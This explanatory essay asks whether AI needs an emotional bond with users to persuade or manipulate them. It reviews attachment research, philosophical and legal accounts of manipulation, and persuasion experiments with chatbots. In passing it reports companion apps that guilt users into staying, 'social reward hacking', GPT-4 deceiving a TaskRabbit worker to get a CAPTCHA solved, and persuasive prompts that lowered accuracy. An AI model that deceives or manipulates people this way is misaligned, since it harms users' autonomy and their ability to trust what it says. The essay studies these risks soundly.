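# Whether AI needs an emotional bond to persuade or manipulate people

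## What attachment, persuasion and manipulation mean here

Chatbots built on large language models, systems trained on vast amounts of text to produce humanlike conversation, now advise people, argue with them, sell to them and keep them company. This gives them some influence over what users think and do. Many people who worry about that influence expect it to come from affection, with users first treating the AI as a friend or partner and then following its suggestions. Others worry more about systems that can change a stranger's mind in a single conversation.

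A woman might talk to an AI companion every evening for months. When she types one night that she is going to bed, the companion might reply that it will be lonely and beg her to stay. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes real companion apps (products whose main offer is an AI friend or partner) that make users feel guilty for leaving. A voter, by contrast, might discuss a political issue for nine minutes with a chatbot he has never used before and change his opinion, as participants in recent experiments have done.

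The voter has no feelings for the chatbot to exploit. The woman may have strong feelings for her companion, but it has only tried to keep her on her phone longer, not to change her opinion of anything. These two cases don't establish that affection matters for her and is irrelevant for him. The companion's plea might also work on someone who installed the app an hour ago, and the voter's opinion might have shifted further if he had been talking to a companion he trusted. Separating these possibilities requires careful definitions, because researchers and journalists use "attachment" and "manipulation" for quite different things.

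### Attachment and its weaker relatives

Emotional attachment is a lasting bond in which a person seeks closeness to a partner, turns to it for comfort and is distressed to lose it. The concept comes from attachment theory, which began with the study of bonds between infants and their caregivers. Researchers have since applied it to people's bonds with pets, deities, objects and robots, as Rabb, Law and colleagues note in *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*.

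Psychologists look for four markers of attachment. The person tries to stay near the partner, physically or in thought (proximity maintenance). Losing the partner, or finding it unavailable, causes distress (separation distress). Under stress, the person goes to the partner for comfort (safe haven). The relationship also provides enough security for the person to deal with the rest of life (secure base). A child who explores a playground because a parent is sitting on the bench is using the parent as a secure base. This marker is easy to forget when the partner is software. Someone who talks to an AI companion for hours and stops seeing friends is seeking closeness, but may have no secure base.

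Rapport is a sense of ease and connection within a conversation. It is weaker than attachment and can arise in minutes, as it does between strangers on a train. Warmth is friendliness in a system's messages, which a developer can adjust regardless of what the user feels. An emotional appeal is a message that works by arousing a feeling such as guilt or fear. For example, a charity's photograph of a hungry child works on donors who have no bond with the charity.

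A parasocial relationship is a person's one-sided bond with a media figure or character. The idea goes back to Horton and Wohl's work on how audiences relate to media figures. *Loneliness to consumption intention*, a study of companion apps, extends it to AI characters. Unlike a television presenter, these characters answer the user personally and in real time, which can make the relationship feel mutual.

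The begging message would still be warm and appeal to guilt if it were sent to a new user on the first evening. It might also draw on a little rapport, but the user would not yet have formed an attachment.

### Whether people are attached to chatbots

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that users of AI companions show all four markers. According to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, some of his evidence comes from a study of 14 users of Replika, a widely used companion app, who kept the AI close by using it routinely at lunch or before bed. In another study, Replika users rated their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. Users also show signs of separation distress. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some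 users grieve when a companion gets a personality update, and the systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* includes interviews in which users described the same kind of loss after updates and technical glitches.

A stricter reading of the literature reaches the opposite conclusion. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team under Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University. The reviewers examined what earlier researchers had measured, as opposed to what they had called it, and kept physical robots separate from software. They selected 12 original studies, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints, from literature spanning 2010 to 2025. They concluded that people form connections with robots and chatbots that matter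 to them, but that the studies don't show that these bonds are true attachment. The studies also don't establish a distinct behavioural addiction. According to the scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, clinicians have no official diagnosis for addiction to social chatbots.

One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90 percent reported loneliness and 90 percent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported comes close to the safe-haven marker of attachment. But we can't tell from these figures whether the students would have been distressed to lose the app, or whether it helped them face anything else in their lives.

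The review has its own weaknesses. It interprets studies without pooling their results and does not cover every relevant study. The logs of the original database search were lost, so the team had to check every included source against published records. Although 12 studies failed to demonstrate attachment, better measurement might still find it in some users. Still, Guler, Coskun and Baser, in *Rethinking human-AI "attachment" in family systems*, also question whether conversational AI can serve as an attachment figure. They offer other explanations for the same behaviour, including habit formation and anthropomorphism, the tendency to credit a machine with human thoughts and feelings. A person who opens the same app every night may be attached to it or may just have a habit. Mitchell and Jeon, who reviewed 30 studies of bonds with robots, complained that such work rarely builds on established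 attachment theory.

Questionnaires have not settled whether people's bonds with AI are genuine attachment. The AI Attachment Scale has 15 items, and its developers tested it on 1,259 people across five studies. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* lists the three things the scale measures: emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Closeness includes comfort, so it overlaps with the safe haven, but the scale has no separate subscale for separation distress or the secure base. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of attachment than the scale's name suggests. Andree Hartanto, one of its developers, told Research@SMU (2026) that without valid measures it is hard to know whether a study has captured attachment, dependency, liking, trust or general use of technology. Researchers at Waseda University, who built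 a different scale to measure anxiety and avoidance toward AI, cautioned that their findings do not show genuine attachment.

Whether one can defend the claim that AI needs attachment to influence people depends on how strictly attachment is defined. Few users may meet the four-marker test, which would make the claim hard to maintain. Under a loose test that counts nine pleasant minutes as attachment, the claim is almost impossible to refute, since nearly every successful conversation involves some rapport. "Bond" is a useful middle term for a lasting felt connection to a particular system, whether or not it passes the strict test. Bonds in this sense are much less controversial. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) finds that chatbots and people can influence each other over frequent and varied conversations, and that users can feel supported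 and connected as a result.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Experiments on opinions usually report it in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100, so a person whose support for a policy rises from 50 to 58 after a conversation has moved 8 points. Reliance, a separate outcome, is following an AI's advice when making a decision. Someone can buy the phone a chatbot recommends without changing any opinion about phones.

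Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. This wording is a compromise, because philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) starts from ten tactics that one person might use to change another's plans. They include exaggerating the advantages of what the manipulator wants, making the other person feel guilty, heightening a fear, nagging, and making the person doubt their own judgement. Only one of the ten, threatening to withdraw friendship, presupposes that the two are friends. Another, charming the person into wanting to please the manipulator, creates a liking that may not have existed before.

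The most intuitive account is that manipulation bypasses reason, but taken literally this covers little beyond subliminal advertising and hypnosis as popular culture imagines them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a more usable account, in which manipulation is influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. A chatbot can manipulate people in this sense without an emotional bond, for example by quietly leaving out every argument for one side. One objection is that people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulation, though both are hard to miss. Radim Belohrad answers that manipulators hide their intentions, even when their influence is obvious. His account would cover an AI companion whose apparent loneliness serves to raise its maker's usage figures, but it works less well for a teenager who nags for a new phone and openly wants one.

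Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. Lying is the plainest example, but Robert Noggle's 1996 version also covers causing desires and emotions that fall short of the norms for them, such as guilt that the situation does not warrant. The woman and her companion fit this account well. If the program does not suffer when she logs off, her guilt rests on a mistake that the program encouraged. Trickery does not need a bond either, since people can lie to strangers, but a false friendship can be a very good way to trick someone, as when Iago poses as Othello's friend.

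A bond comes closest to being essential when manipulation takes the form of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it because doing so seems likely to improve relations with the doctor. The doctor's displeasure puts pressure on the patient only if the patient cares about it. But the account requires only that refusing have some unpleasant consequence, and a bond is one source of such consequences among several. Nagging, for example, is tiresome whoever does it. Most philosophers who write about pressure also claim only that some manipulation works this way.

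Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition of manipulation combines deception with playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Attachment could be such a weakness, but so could loneliness, vanity or being in a hurry. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen replaces strict definitions with a cluster of features, including hiddenness and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. No single feature has to be present in every case, so on his view manipulation doesn't require an emotional bond.

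Under each of these accounts, some emotional appeals are not manipulative. Graphic pictures of the damage smoking does are not obviously manipulative, even when smokers learn nothing new from them, and it may be fair to make someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan. Whether an appeal is manipulative depends on whether the feeling it evokes suits the situation and helps the person weigh it.

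### The legal wording

Many of the philosophical definitions depend on what the manipulator intends, which makes them hard to apply to a program. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act partly avoids this problem. Its first ban covers AI systems whose techniques are subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" and are meant to distort people's behaviour significantly, or in fact do so, by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Intention still matters to some extent because of the word "purposefully", but the distortion of behaviour does not have to be intended.

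The second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. These grounds were already in the draft described by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), and the final Act kept them. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which adds that each situation needs its own assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the bans' underlying goal as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions.

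Neither ban mentions an emotional bond, and a system can break the first in a single conversation with a stranger. Attachment is not a listed vulnerability, although a lawyer might argue that an isolated person is in a "specific social situation". For the begging companion, the harm threshold is probably the harder obstacle, because one late night is unlikely to count as significant harm, though months of disrupted sleep might. The political chatbot would fall outside the first ban if it persuaded the voter with accurate arguments, however much his views changed.

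### What a bond could do

So neither the philosophers nor the EU's legislators define manipulation as requiring an emotional bond. Whether a bond affects how well manipulation works is a separate, empirical question, and it could do so in several ways.

An emotional bond could be necessary, meaning that AI cannot persuade or manipulate people without one. This is the boldest claim and the easiest to test, since one sound counterexample refutes it. Or a bond could be sufficient by itself, in which case attached users would drift toward their AI companion's apparent views even if nobody designed the companion to promote them.

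Attachment could amplify persuasion or manipulation without being necessary for either. Statisticians call this a moderator. It might work through trust. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism*, a study of students who use conversational AI for learning, suggests that users can become attached to a system before they have carefully judged its reliability, and that this attachment can make them more willing to rely on its recommendations.

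A bond could also aid persuasion or manipulation indirectly, by bringing people back and getting them to disclose things about themselves. A companion's message need not be more convincing than the same message from a stranger, but the companion will send more messages and have more personal information to use in them. A review by Hartanto and colleagues, which SMU (Singapore Management University) summarises, lists data exploitation, commercial persuasion and emotional dependence among the risks of AI companionship.

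Finally, the bond may itself be the product. Many consumer AI apps make money from engagement, and a company that sells companionship has a reason to prolong it. In the case of the woman at bedtime, the app influences her to keep the relationship going, not to change her opinion or sell her something else.

If a bond only amplifies an effect, it is not necessary for that effect. A bond can be an amplifier, a channel and a product at the same time, but each of these roles needs its own evidence.

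### A worked example with invented numbers

A relationship-seeking AI is trained or steered to show personality, disclose things about itself and signal investment in the user. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to two groups, one that spends a month with such an AI and one that doesn't, and everyone in the first group forms a bond with it. Everyone in both groups then has one conversation with the same AI, which argues for a tax on sugary drinks with half of each group and talks about gardening with the other half. Afterwards, they all rate their support for the tax from 0 to 100. The averages below are invented.

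| | AI talks about gardening | AI argues for the tax | Effect of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | 50 | 58 | 8 points |
| Bond | 51 | 63 | 12 points |

Only the "no bond" row is relevant to whether a bond is necessary. People without a bond moved from 50 to 58 when the AI argued with them, so a bond is not necessary for this effect, however large the numbers in the "bond" row are. If they had stayed at 50, the claim that a bond is necessary would have survived, although one experiment that finds no effect without a bond does not prove that none is possible.

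Measuring amplification requires all four groups. The attempt had an effect of 12 points with a bond and 8 without, so the bond added 4. Comparing only the two groups that heard the argument, 63 against 58, gives 5 points because it includes the 1-point difference between bonded and unbonded people when the AI talked about gardening. That 1-point difference is the test of sufficiency, and here it shows that the bond alone did almost nothing. Comparing 63 with 50 is even less accurate because it attributes all 13 points to the bond.

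Amplification is also much harder to detect. The 4-point difference is half the size of the 8-point effect and combines the random error of four averages instead of two. If variation is equal in every group, researchers would need eight times as many people in each group to measure the difference as reliably as the effect. So they can have strong evidence that a bond isn't necessary long before they know much about amplification.

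Outside the laboratory, people choose their own companions, which also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the bond. Dolan cites a study in which people who worry more about rejection reported both stronger attachment to chatbots and more problematic use. If such people are also easier to persuade, companion users would be persuaded more than other people even if the bond had no effect.

The table cannot show whether a bond acts as a channel, because it gives everyone exactly one conversation. Suppose people with a bond open the app on 20 days a month and others on 5, and the AI argues for something on one in five of those days. The bonded users then face four attempts a month and the others one, even if each attempt works equally well in both groups and the experiment therefore finds no amplification.

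What the 8 points show also depends on what the AI says in the "argues for the tax" column. If it used accurate arguments, the 8 points show that an AI can persuade people without a bond, but they are little evidence about manipulation. To test manipulation, the researchers would have to let the AI lie or arouse unwarranted guilt, and then look at the same "no bond" row. The result is also limited to opinions about a tax. An AI that can shift someone's view of a drinks tax without a bond may be unable to talk the same person out of their savings.

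## What theories of persuasion and studies of human persuaders predict

Psychologists and political scientists studied how liking affects persuasion long before capable chatbots existed. Their theories give several reasons to expect that a bond with an AI would make it more persuasive, but their experiments support this less than the theories might suggest.

### The argument for intimacy

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *The Economist* in 2023 that AI would gain influence through intimacy, and returned to the subject in the *New York Times* a year later. Harari (2024), in *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human*, starts from the premises that a bot needs no feelings of its own to make people feel attached to it, and that an intimate friend can sway opinions in a way that mass media cannot. He adds that chatbots can form such relationships with millions of people at once,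 so whoever controls them could use the relationships to win votes, sell products or spread beliefs.

The starting point is reasonable, since many users do form bonds with chatbots, but the comparison between a friend and the mass media is weak. Friends differ from broadcasts in more than affection, because they answer objections, know what the listener already thinks and can choose their moment. A chatbot can also answer a first-time user's objections, and it can find out what the user thinks by asking. So even if friends are far more persuasive than television, affection may not be the reason.

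Harari's examples don't show which of the two explanations is right. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious, and Google fired him after he went public. Harari says Lemoine acted from moral duty, which a person can feel toward a being he has no bond with. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged 5,280 messages with a Replika companion called Sarai, which had called his plan "very wise". His case looks much more like the influence of a bond, though Harari acknowledges that Chail thought of the plan himself and apparently had mental difficulties before he started using the chatbot.

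Another of Harari's examples involves no bond. In a test before its release, OpenAI's model GPT-4 asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that people find social contact rewarding and respond socially to technology that gives social cues and seems to speak for itself. After a few exchanges with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, its creator's secretary asked him to leave the room, although she knew it was a program. Modern systems can also remember a user and carry out tasks, which makes separate conversations feel like a continuing relationship with a partner who would be hard to replace. Users may then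 feel indebted to the AI or want to please it, and so take its advice more readily. A system trained to produce long conversations or high ratings could learn to exploit this at the expense of the user's long-term well-being, which Kirk and colleagues call "social reward hacking".

The idea that closeness makes people more likely to take advice rests on studies of advice between people, who are more inclined to accept it from those they feel connected to and resemble. But people who are close have usually also seen how good each other's past advice was. Someone may follow a friend's advice out of affection or because the friend has been right before, and it would be just as hard to tell which reason applied to a user who had consulted an AI for a year.

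Neither Harari nor Kirk and colleagues claim that AI needs a bond to influence people. Kirk and colleagues suggest that studies of single exchanges may underestimate how persuasive AI becomes in a sustained relationship. They also worry that a relationship could gradually change what users want. Asking users about a drinks tax before and after one conversation would not detect that change.

### The argument for the message

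The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that when people with opposing politics receive the same information, their views tend to shift slightly in the same direction. If he is right, a persuader mainly needs relevant information that the listener lacks, and language models have plenty of it. Affection might still help a persuader get someone to listen, but most of the change in that person's views would then come from the information.

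The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, is consistent with both positions. "Elaboration" means careful thought about a message. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes the model's two routes to persuasion. People on the central route weigh the arguments, while people on the peripheral route rely on surface cues, such as the speaker's attractiveness, the number of arguments or whether other people agree. People take the peripheral route when they lack the motivation or ability to think hard, and the opinions they form that way are more likely to change later.

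Liking the source is a typical surface cue. A user who likes a chatbot may simply buy the toothpaste it recommends. If it recommends moving a pension, the same user has good reason to check the argument, so liking should matter less. This suggests that a bond would have its largest effect on decisions people don't care much about, and that the effect would often wear off.

In Petty and Cacioppo's full account, liking can also affect how people think. A listener who is unsure whether a message deserves attention may listen more closely to someone likeable, which helps a persuader with good arguments and hurts one with bad arguments. A listener who is already thinking hard may interpret ambiguous evidence in a friend's favour. Under this model, affection can still influence someone deciding about a pension, but it is unlikely to replace the argument altogether.

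Two rival models describe persuasion differently. In the heuristic-systematic model, people can use mental shortcuts and careful analysis at the same time. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* explains that how deeply they think depends on whether they want to be accurate or have another motive, such as social conformity. A user who wants to stay on good terms with an AI companion has a motive other than accuracy, even when the subject is important. The unimodel has no separate routes for arguments and cues. People treat both as evidence and judge how relevant each is, so "this AI has never let me down" would count as one more reason to believe it.

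### Warmth and competence

Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick proposed that people judge others mainly on warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions). Because warmth in this sense is about perceived motives, a chatbot can write friendly messages and still not seem warm, for instance if users suspect that it is trying to sell them something.

The model suggests that whether warmth or competence matters more depends on what a person wants from the source. Someone looking for company mainly needs a partner who means well, while someone asking whether two medicines are safe together needs a source that knows the answer. Competence should therefore matter more when people want to be accurate. Warmth still matters in those cases, because getting advice from an expert who wishes the patient harm is worse than getting no expert advice.

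Research on social media influencers fits this prediction fairly well. Han and Balabanis, in *Meta-analysis of social media influencer impact*, combined 250 effect sizes from 53 studies. For attitudes, they found that source credibility theory, which explains persuasion by the source's trustworthiness and expertise, was the most robust framework. Theories of one-sided bonds also played an essential role. Trustworthiness is partly a judgement about motives, so the finding doesn't clearly favour competence over warmth. But believing that influencers are honest and know their subject is different from feeling close to them.

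### Resistance to persuasion

People often resist when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. In Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model, people use what they know about persuasion tactics to cope with such attempts. A shopper who recognises a sales pitch, for example, may discount the compliments that come with it. According to Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, people who feel pushed may also defend their freedom to choose by doing the opposite.

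A bond could lower this resistance in several ways. People tend to assume that friends have good motives, so they are less likely to look for tactics. A friend can also raise a subject in passing without seeming to pitch it, and arguing with a friend is unpleasant. But a bond could backfire if the user discovered an ulterior motive. An AI companion that suddenly recommended its maker's investment product might provoke more anger than an advertisement would.

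Television producers have tried to use this effect for public health. *A Longitudinal Study on the Effects of Parasocial Relationships and Breakups* explains that entertainment-education programmes are designed to persuade, but put the lesson inside a story to attract viewers who would never look for health information. The programmes also rely on social cognitive theory, which holds that people are more likely to adopt a behaviour they have seen demonstrated than one they have only heard recommended. A character who takes up exercise on screen may therefore influence viewers by example, whether or not they feel close to the character.

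### Bonds with media figures

Parasocial relationships, such as a viewer's attachment to a television character, are the closest human precedent for bonds with AI companions, although the character can't answer back. In *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, a meta-analysis of 120 studies from four decades, Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020) found that these relationships were strongly correlated with persuasive outcomes. This is the best quantitative support from outside AI for the intimacy argument.

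The same meta-analysis complicates that argument. Tukachinsky and colleagues distinguished lasting parasocial relationships from parasocial interactions, the feeling of being in contact with a media figure while watching. The two were only moderately correlated, but their effects on persuasive outcomes did not differ. Parasocial interaction resembles rapport more than attachment, so a brief sense of connection may be associated with as much persuasion as a lasting bond. Lasting relationships predicted involvement with the media more strongly than parasocial interactions did. This fits the idea that a bond persuades partly by exposing people to more messages, although involvement can mean absorption in a story as well as time spent watching.

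Correlations like these cannot show that the bond caused the persuasion. People form stronger bonds with media figures they find similar to themselves, competent and credible, according to the review *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters*. Those qualities are also persuasive by themselves. A viewer might both like a doctor on YouTube and take her advice because she seems to know her subject, in which case the liking would not have contributed to the persuasion. Agreement can also produce liking, since people warm to those who share their views. Fans also watch more videos, so they hear the message more often, and the repetition may be what persuades them.

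Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues (2022), in *Parasocial relationships on YouTube reduce prejudice towards mental health issues*, tried to avoid this problem by creating the bond themselves. They analysed responses from 320 native English-speaking adults who did not know the two YouTube creators in the study.

Participants first watched a nine-minute video in which one of two creators answered increasingly personal questions. One group then watched the same creator talk about living with borderline personality disorder. Another group also watched her talk about the disorder, but their first video had featured the other creator. A control group only watched her answer the personal questions.

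Both groups that watched the talk about the disorder reported less prejudice than the control group. On a scale from 1 to 7, prejudice averaged 2.53 among people who had already met the speaker, 2.57 among people who had not, and 2.76 in the control group. The reduction was roughly a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers varied. The tiny difference between the two groups that watched the talk was not statistically significant. Neither group became more willing to volunteer or to receive information about campaigns.

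The first video failed to produce a stronger bond, so this result does not refute amplification. After the talk, people who had already met the speaker in that introductory video rated their bond with her at 3.87 out of 7, and people who were new to her rated it at 3.91. The talk alone created about as much connection as the introduction and the talk together. A persuader may therefore not need to build rapport first, since a personal and candid message can build it.

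Participants with a stronger bond also tended to be less prejudiced, with a correlation of -0.296, so the bond statistically accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in prejudice. Lotun and colleagues interpret the bond as the mechanism, and their causal analysis supports an effect of the video. But they tried to vary the bond and failed, and people who were less prejudiced from the start may have found it easier to like a woman with the disorder.

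*Social media influencers can increase collective political beliefs and actions* (Merz and von Sikorski, 2025) reports two experiments and a field study with 2,960 participants in total. Influencers' messages increased people's intentions to take political action, particularly among followers with strong parasocial ties, and repeated exposure reinforced the effects. We would expect the stronger effect among these followers if bonds amplify persuasion, but they may also differ from other followers in their politics or their trust.

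In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned some of 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators between August and December 2024. Some creators mostly covered politics, while others mostly covered subjects such as food or fashion and occasionally raised political issues. To get people to watch, the researchers paid some participants $20 for each quiz they passed on the creators' non-political content. These participants' political attitudes moved by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be a shift of 2.5 to 5 points.

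The mostly apolitical creators changed policy views about as much as the political ones did, despite posting far fewer political videos. Participants also found the apolitical creators more informative and trustworthy. The theory of resistance would predict this, since viewers who came for recipes have less reason to be on guard. The effects were largest among participants who felt most connected to their creators and trusted them most. However, Chmel and colleagues randomised whom people followed, not how connected they felt, so this finding has the same weakness as the earlier correlations.

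A bond, or even a habit, can influence people indirectly. In one group, participants whom the researchers paid to follow entirely non-political creators became more conservative. The quiz payments had increased overall social media use by about 10 percent, and Chmel and colleagues think these participants probably saw more of the right-leaning content that was then prominent online. If so, the creators they had come to like kept them on the platform, where other people persuaded them.

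### Liking and conversations between strangers

Liking is one of psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence, along with reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof, authority, scarcity and unity (a sense of shared identity). A stranger can use most of these. In a 1971 experiment by Dennis Regan, people bought more raffle tickets from a man who had earlier brought them a soft drink they hadn't asked for. Among those who had received the drink, how much they liked him made little difference to how many tickets they bought. Liking can increase compliance, but so can a small favour, and chatbots routinely do favours for their users.

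Deep canvassing is a harder test of what strangers can achieve. Canvassers have long, nonjudgmental conversations with voters, in which both sides talk about their own experiences. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman studied 230 canvassers who spoke with 6,869 voters about transgender rights and undocumented immigrants. Good Authority's *How can you change minds on hot button political issues?* reports that voters became more supportive of both groups and that the change lasted at least several months. Human persuaders, at least, can therefore change opinions lastingly without an emotional bond.

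The effects were small. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment on immigration, hostile attitudes fell by about 0.08 standard deviations. Otherwise identical conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect. This is evidence against the view that information alone persuades people, and voters may have changed their minds because someone had listened to them kindly.

*Listen for a change?* reports a direct test of that explanation. Professional canvassers talked by video with 1,485 people in the United States about unauthorised immigration, for about ten minutes each. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practised high-quality, nonjudgmental listening. This gave four groups, as in the invented drinks-tax experiment, with listening in place of the bond.

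The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and the effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the message more thoroughly, but it did not make the story more persuasive. This is also surprising under the elaboration likelihood model, in which closer attention to an effective message should usually make it more persuasive.

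This experiment is the strongest evidence here against the idea that being liked automatically makes a persuader more effective, because the researchers varied the listening themselves and showed that it improved people's view of the canvasser. They could still have missed a small boost to persuasion, and ten minutes of good listening produces rapport at most. The experiment also suggests that stories persuade better than friendliness, but it doesn't show that facts persuade better than feelings, because a story about an immigrant's life can both inform people and move them.

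### Predictions for AI

Researchers have since had AI do deep canvassing and have tested friendlier chatbots. The theories and the human studies predict different results for such experiments.

| If this is true | Experiments with AI should find |
|---|---|
| A bond is necessary | An AI that the user has just met changes no opinions or decisions |
| A bond amplifies persuasion | The same message works better after people have been randomly assigned to weeks of a relationship-seeking AI |
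| Liking is mainly a surface cue | Friendliness matters most for trivial choices and inattentive users, and its effects fade sooner |
| Competence matters more when people want accuracy | Apparent expertise beats friendliness on factual questions, but not when users want comfort |
| A bond lowers resistance | Telling users that the AI intends to persuade them weakens a stranger's influence more than a companion's |
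| A bond is mainly a channel | Each message works equally well with or without a bond, but bonded users return more often and disclose more |

Experiments with a single conversation can test the first prediction and many of the theories' claims about friendliness and expertise. They can't test the effect of a lasting bond, because one conversation is too short to form one. If people like a friendlier chatbot more but don't find it more persuasive, that would match the listening experiment, but it wouldn't show what happens after a month of regular conversations.

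## Experiments in which an unfamiliar AI changes opinions

Several research groups have tested whether a chatbot can change the opinions of people who have just met it, mostly on political questions, and every group found that it can. This is evidence against the idea that AI needs an emotional bond to persuade people. Someone who still thinks a bond is necessary could reply that people might form a kind of bond within minutes, bring trust from earlier experience with chatbots, or listen only because researchers pay them to.

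### The largest experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest set of experiments. Across its three studies, 42,357 UK adults took part a total of 76,977 times, many of them more than once. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

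Participants first rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. People in the treatment groups then had a text conversation with one of 19 language models. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for one position from a politically balanced list of 707. Participants had to complete at least two exchanges and could continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven exchanges and took nine minutes. Participants then rated the same statements again.

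A control group had no persuasive conversation. The AI's effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, so it excludes changes that come from answering the same questions twice.

Across all the versions of the AI the researchers tested, the average effect was 9.4 percentage points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position. An opponent who would otherwise have rated a policy at 30 therefore rated it at about 45, which is still slightly opposed.

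Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and use of personal data. They used a statistical model, based on data from other conversations, to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. The measured effect of those 500 was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

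A month later, the researchers again contacted the participants who had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained. At least that part of the change was probably real, because people who had moved the slider only to be polite, or without changing their minds, would be unlikely to still do so a month later.

The sample did not represent the UK population, but weighting it by age, sex and education gave much the same results. Few participants dropped out after the researchers assigned them to a group. By the standards of social science, the study is a strong test of whether persuasion requires a lasting bond.

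### What made the AI persuasive

The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as possible, and its effect was 8.3 points. With a prompt to provide plenty of facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points, the largest of the eight.

Two strategies did significantly worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, in which the model appeals to the user's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which it listens before it argues. Deep canvassing is the strategy that most resembles talking to a sympathetic friend, yet the models were more persuasive with no particular strategy. This does not mean that listening put people off, because the comparison is with another persuasive AI.

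Kalla and Broockman found nearly the reverse with human canvassers, whose conversations about immigration had no detectable effect when they used only arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI may be at a disadvantage with methods like deep canvassing, for example because people see it as less empathic. Unlike a chatbot, a canvasser can also talk about a real friend who is an undocumented immigrant. The result therefore measures how well these models used deep canvassing, not how well the method works in general.

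To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the experimental conditions, information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75 percent among models that had received their final training from commercial developers.

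The evidence that claims cause persuasion is weaker than these figures suggest. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the prompts was 0.77, but its plausible range was 0.09 to 0.99. The prompts were assigned at random, but a prompt that asks for evidence can also make a model sound more confident or write more, and those changes may explain some of the effect.

Training also made chatbots more persuasive. In one test, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two freely available models. The method does not rely on any relationship with the user, and it worked even on a small model.

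Giving the model information about the user helped much less. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written explanation, and sometimes also details such as age, gender and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. This small gain is surprising because, according to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, most scholars believe that tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive.

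This finding counts somewhat against the idea that a companion app would persuade people better because it has more information about them. But users may tell a companion app about their divorce or their fear of losing their job, which is different information from the age and voting habits recorded in a survey. Nobody in these experiments had told the AI anything very private.

### The loss of accuracy

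Hackenburg and colleagues judged 81 percent of the models' claims accurate, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. But the changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the information prompt, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other prompts.

In the most persuasive set-up, the AI made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them, or about seven, were false or misleading.

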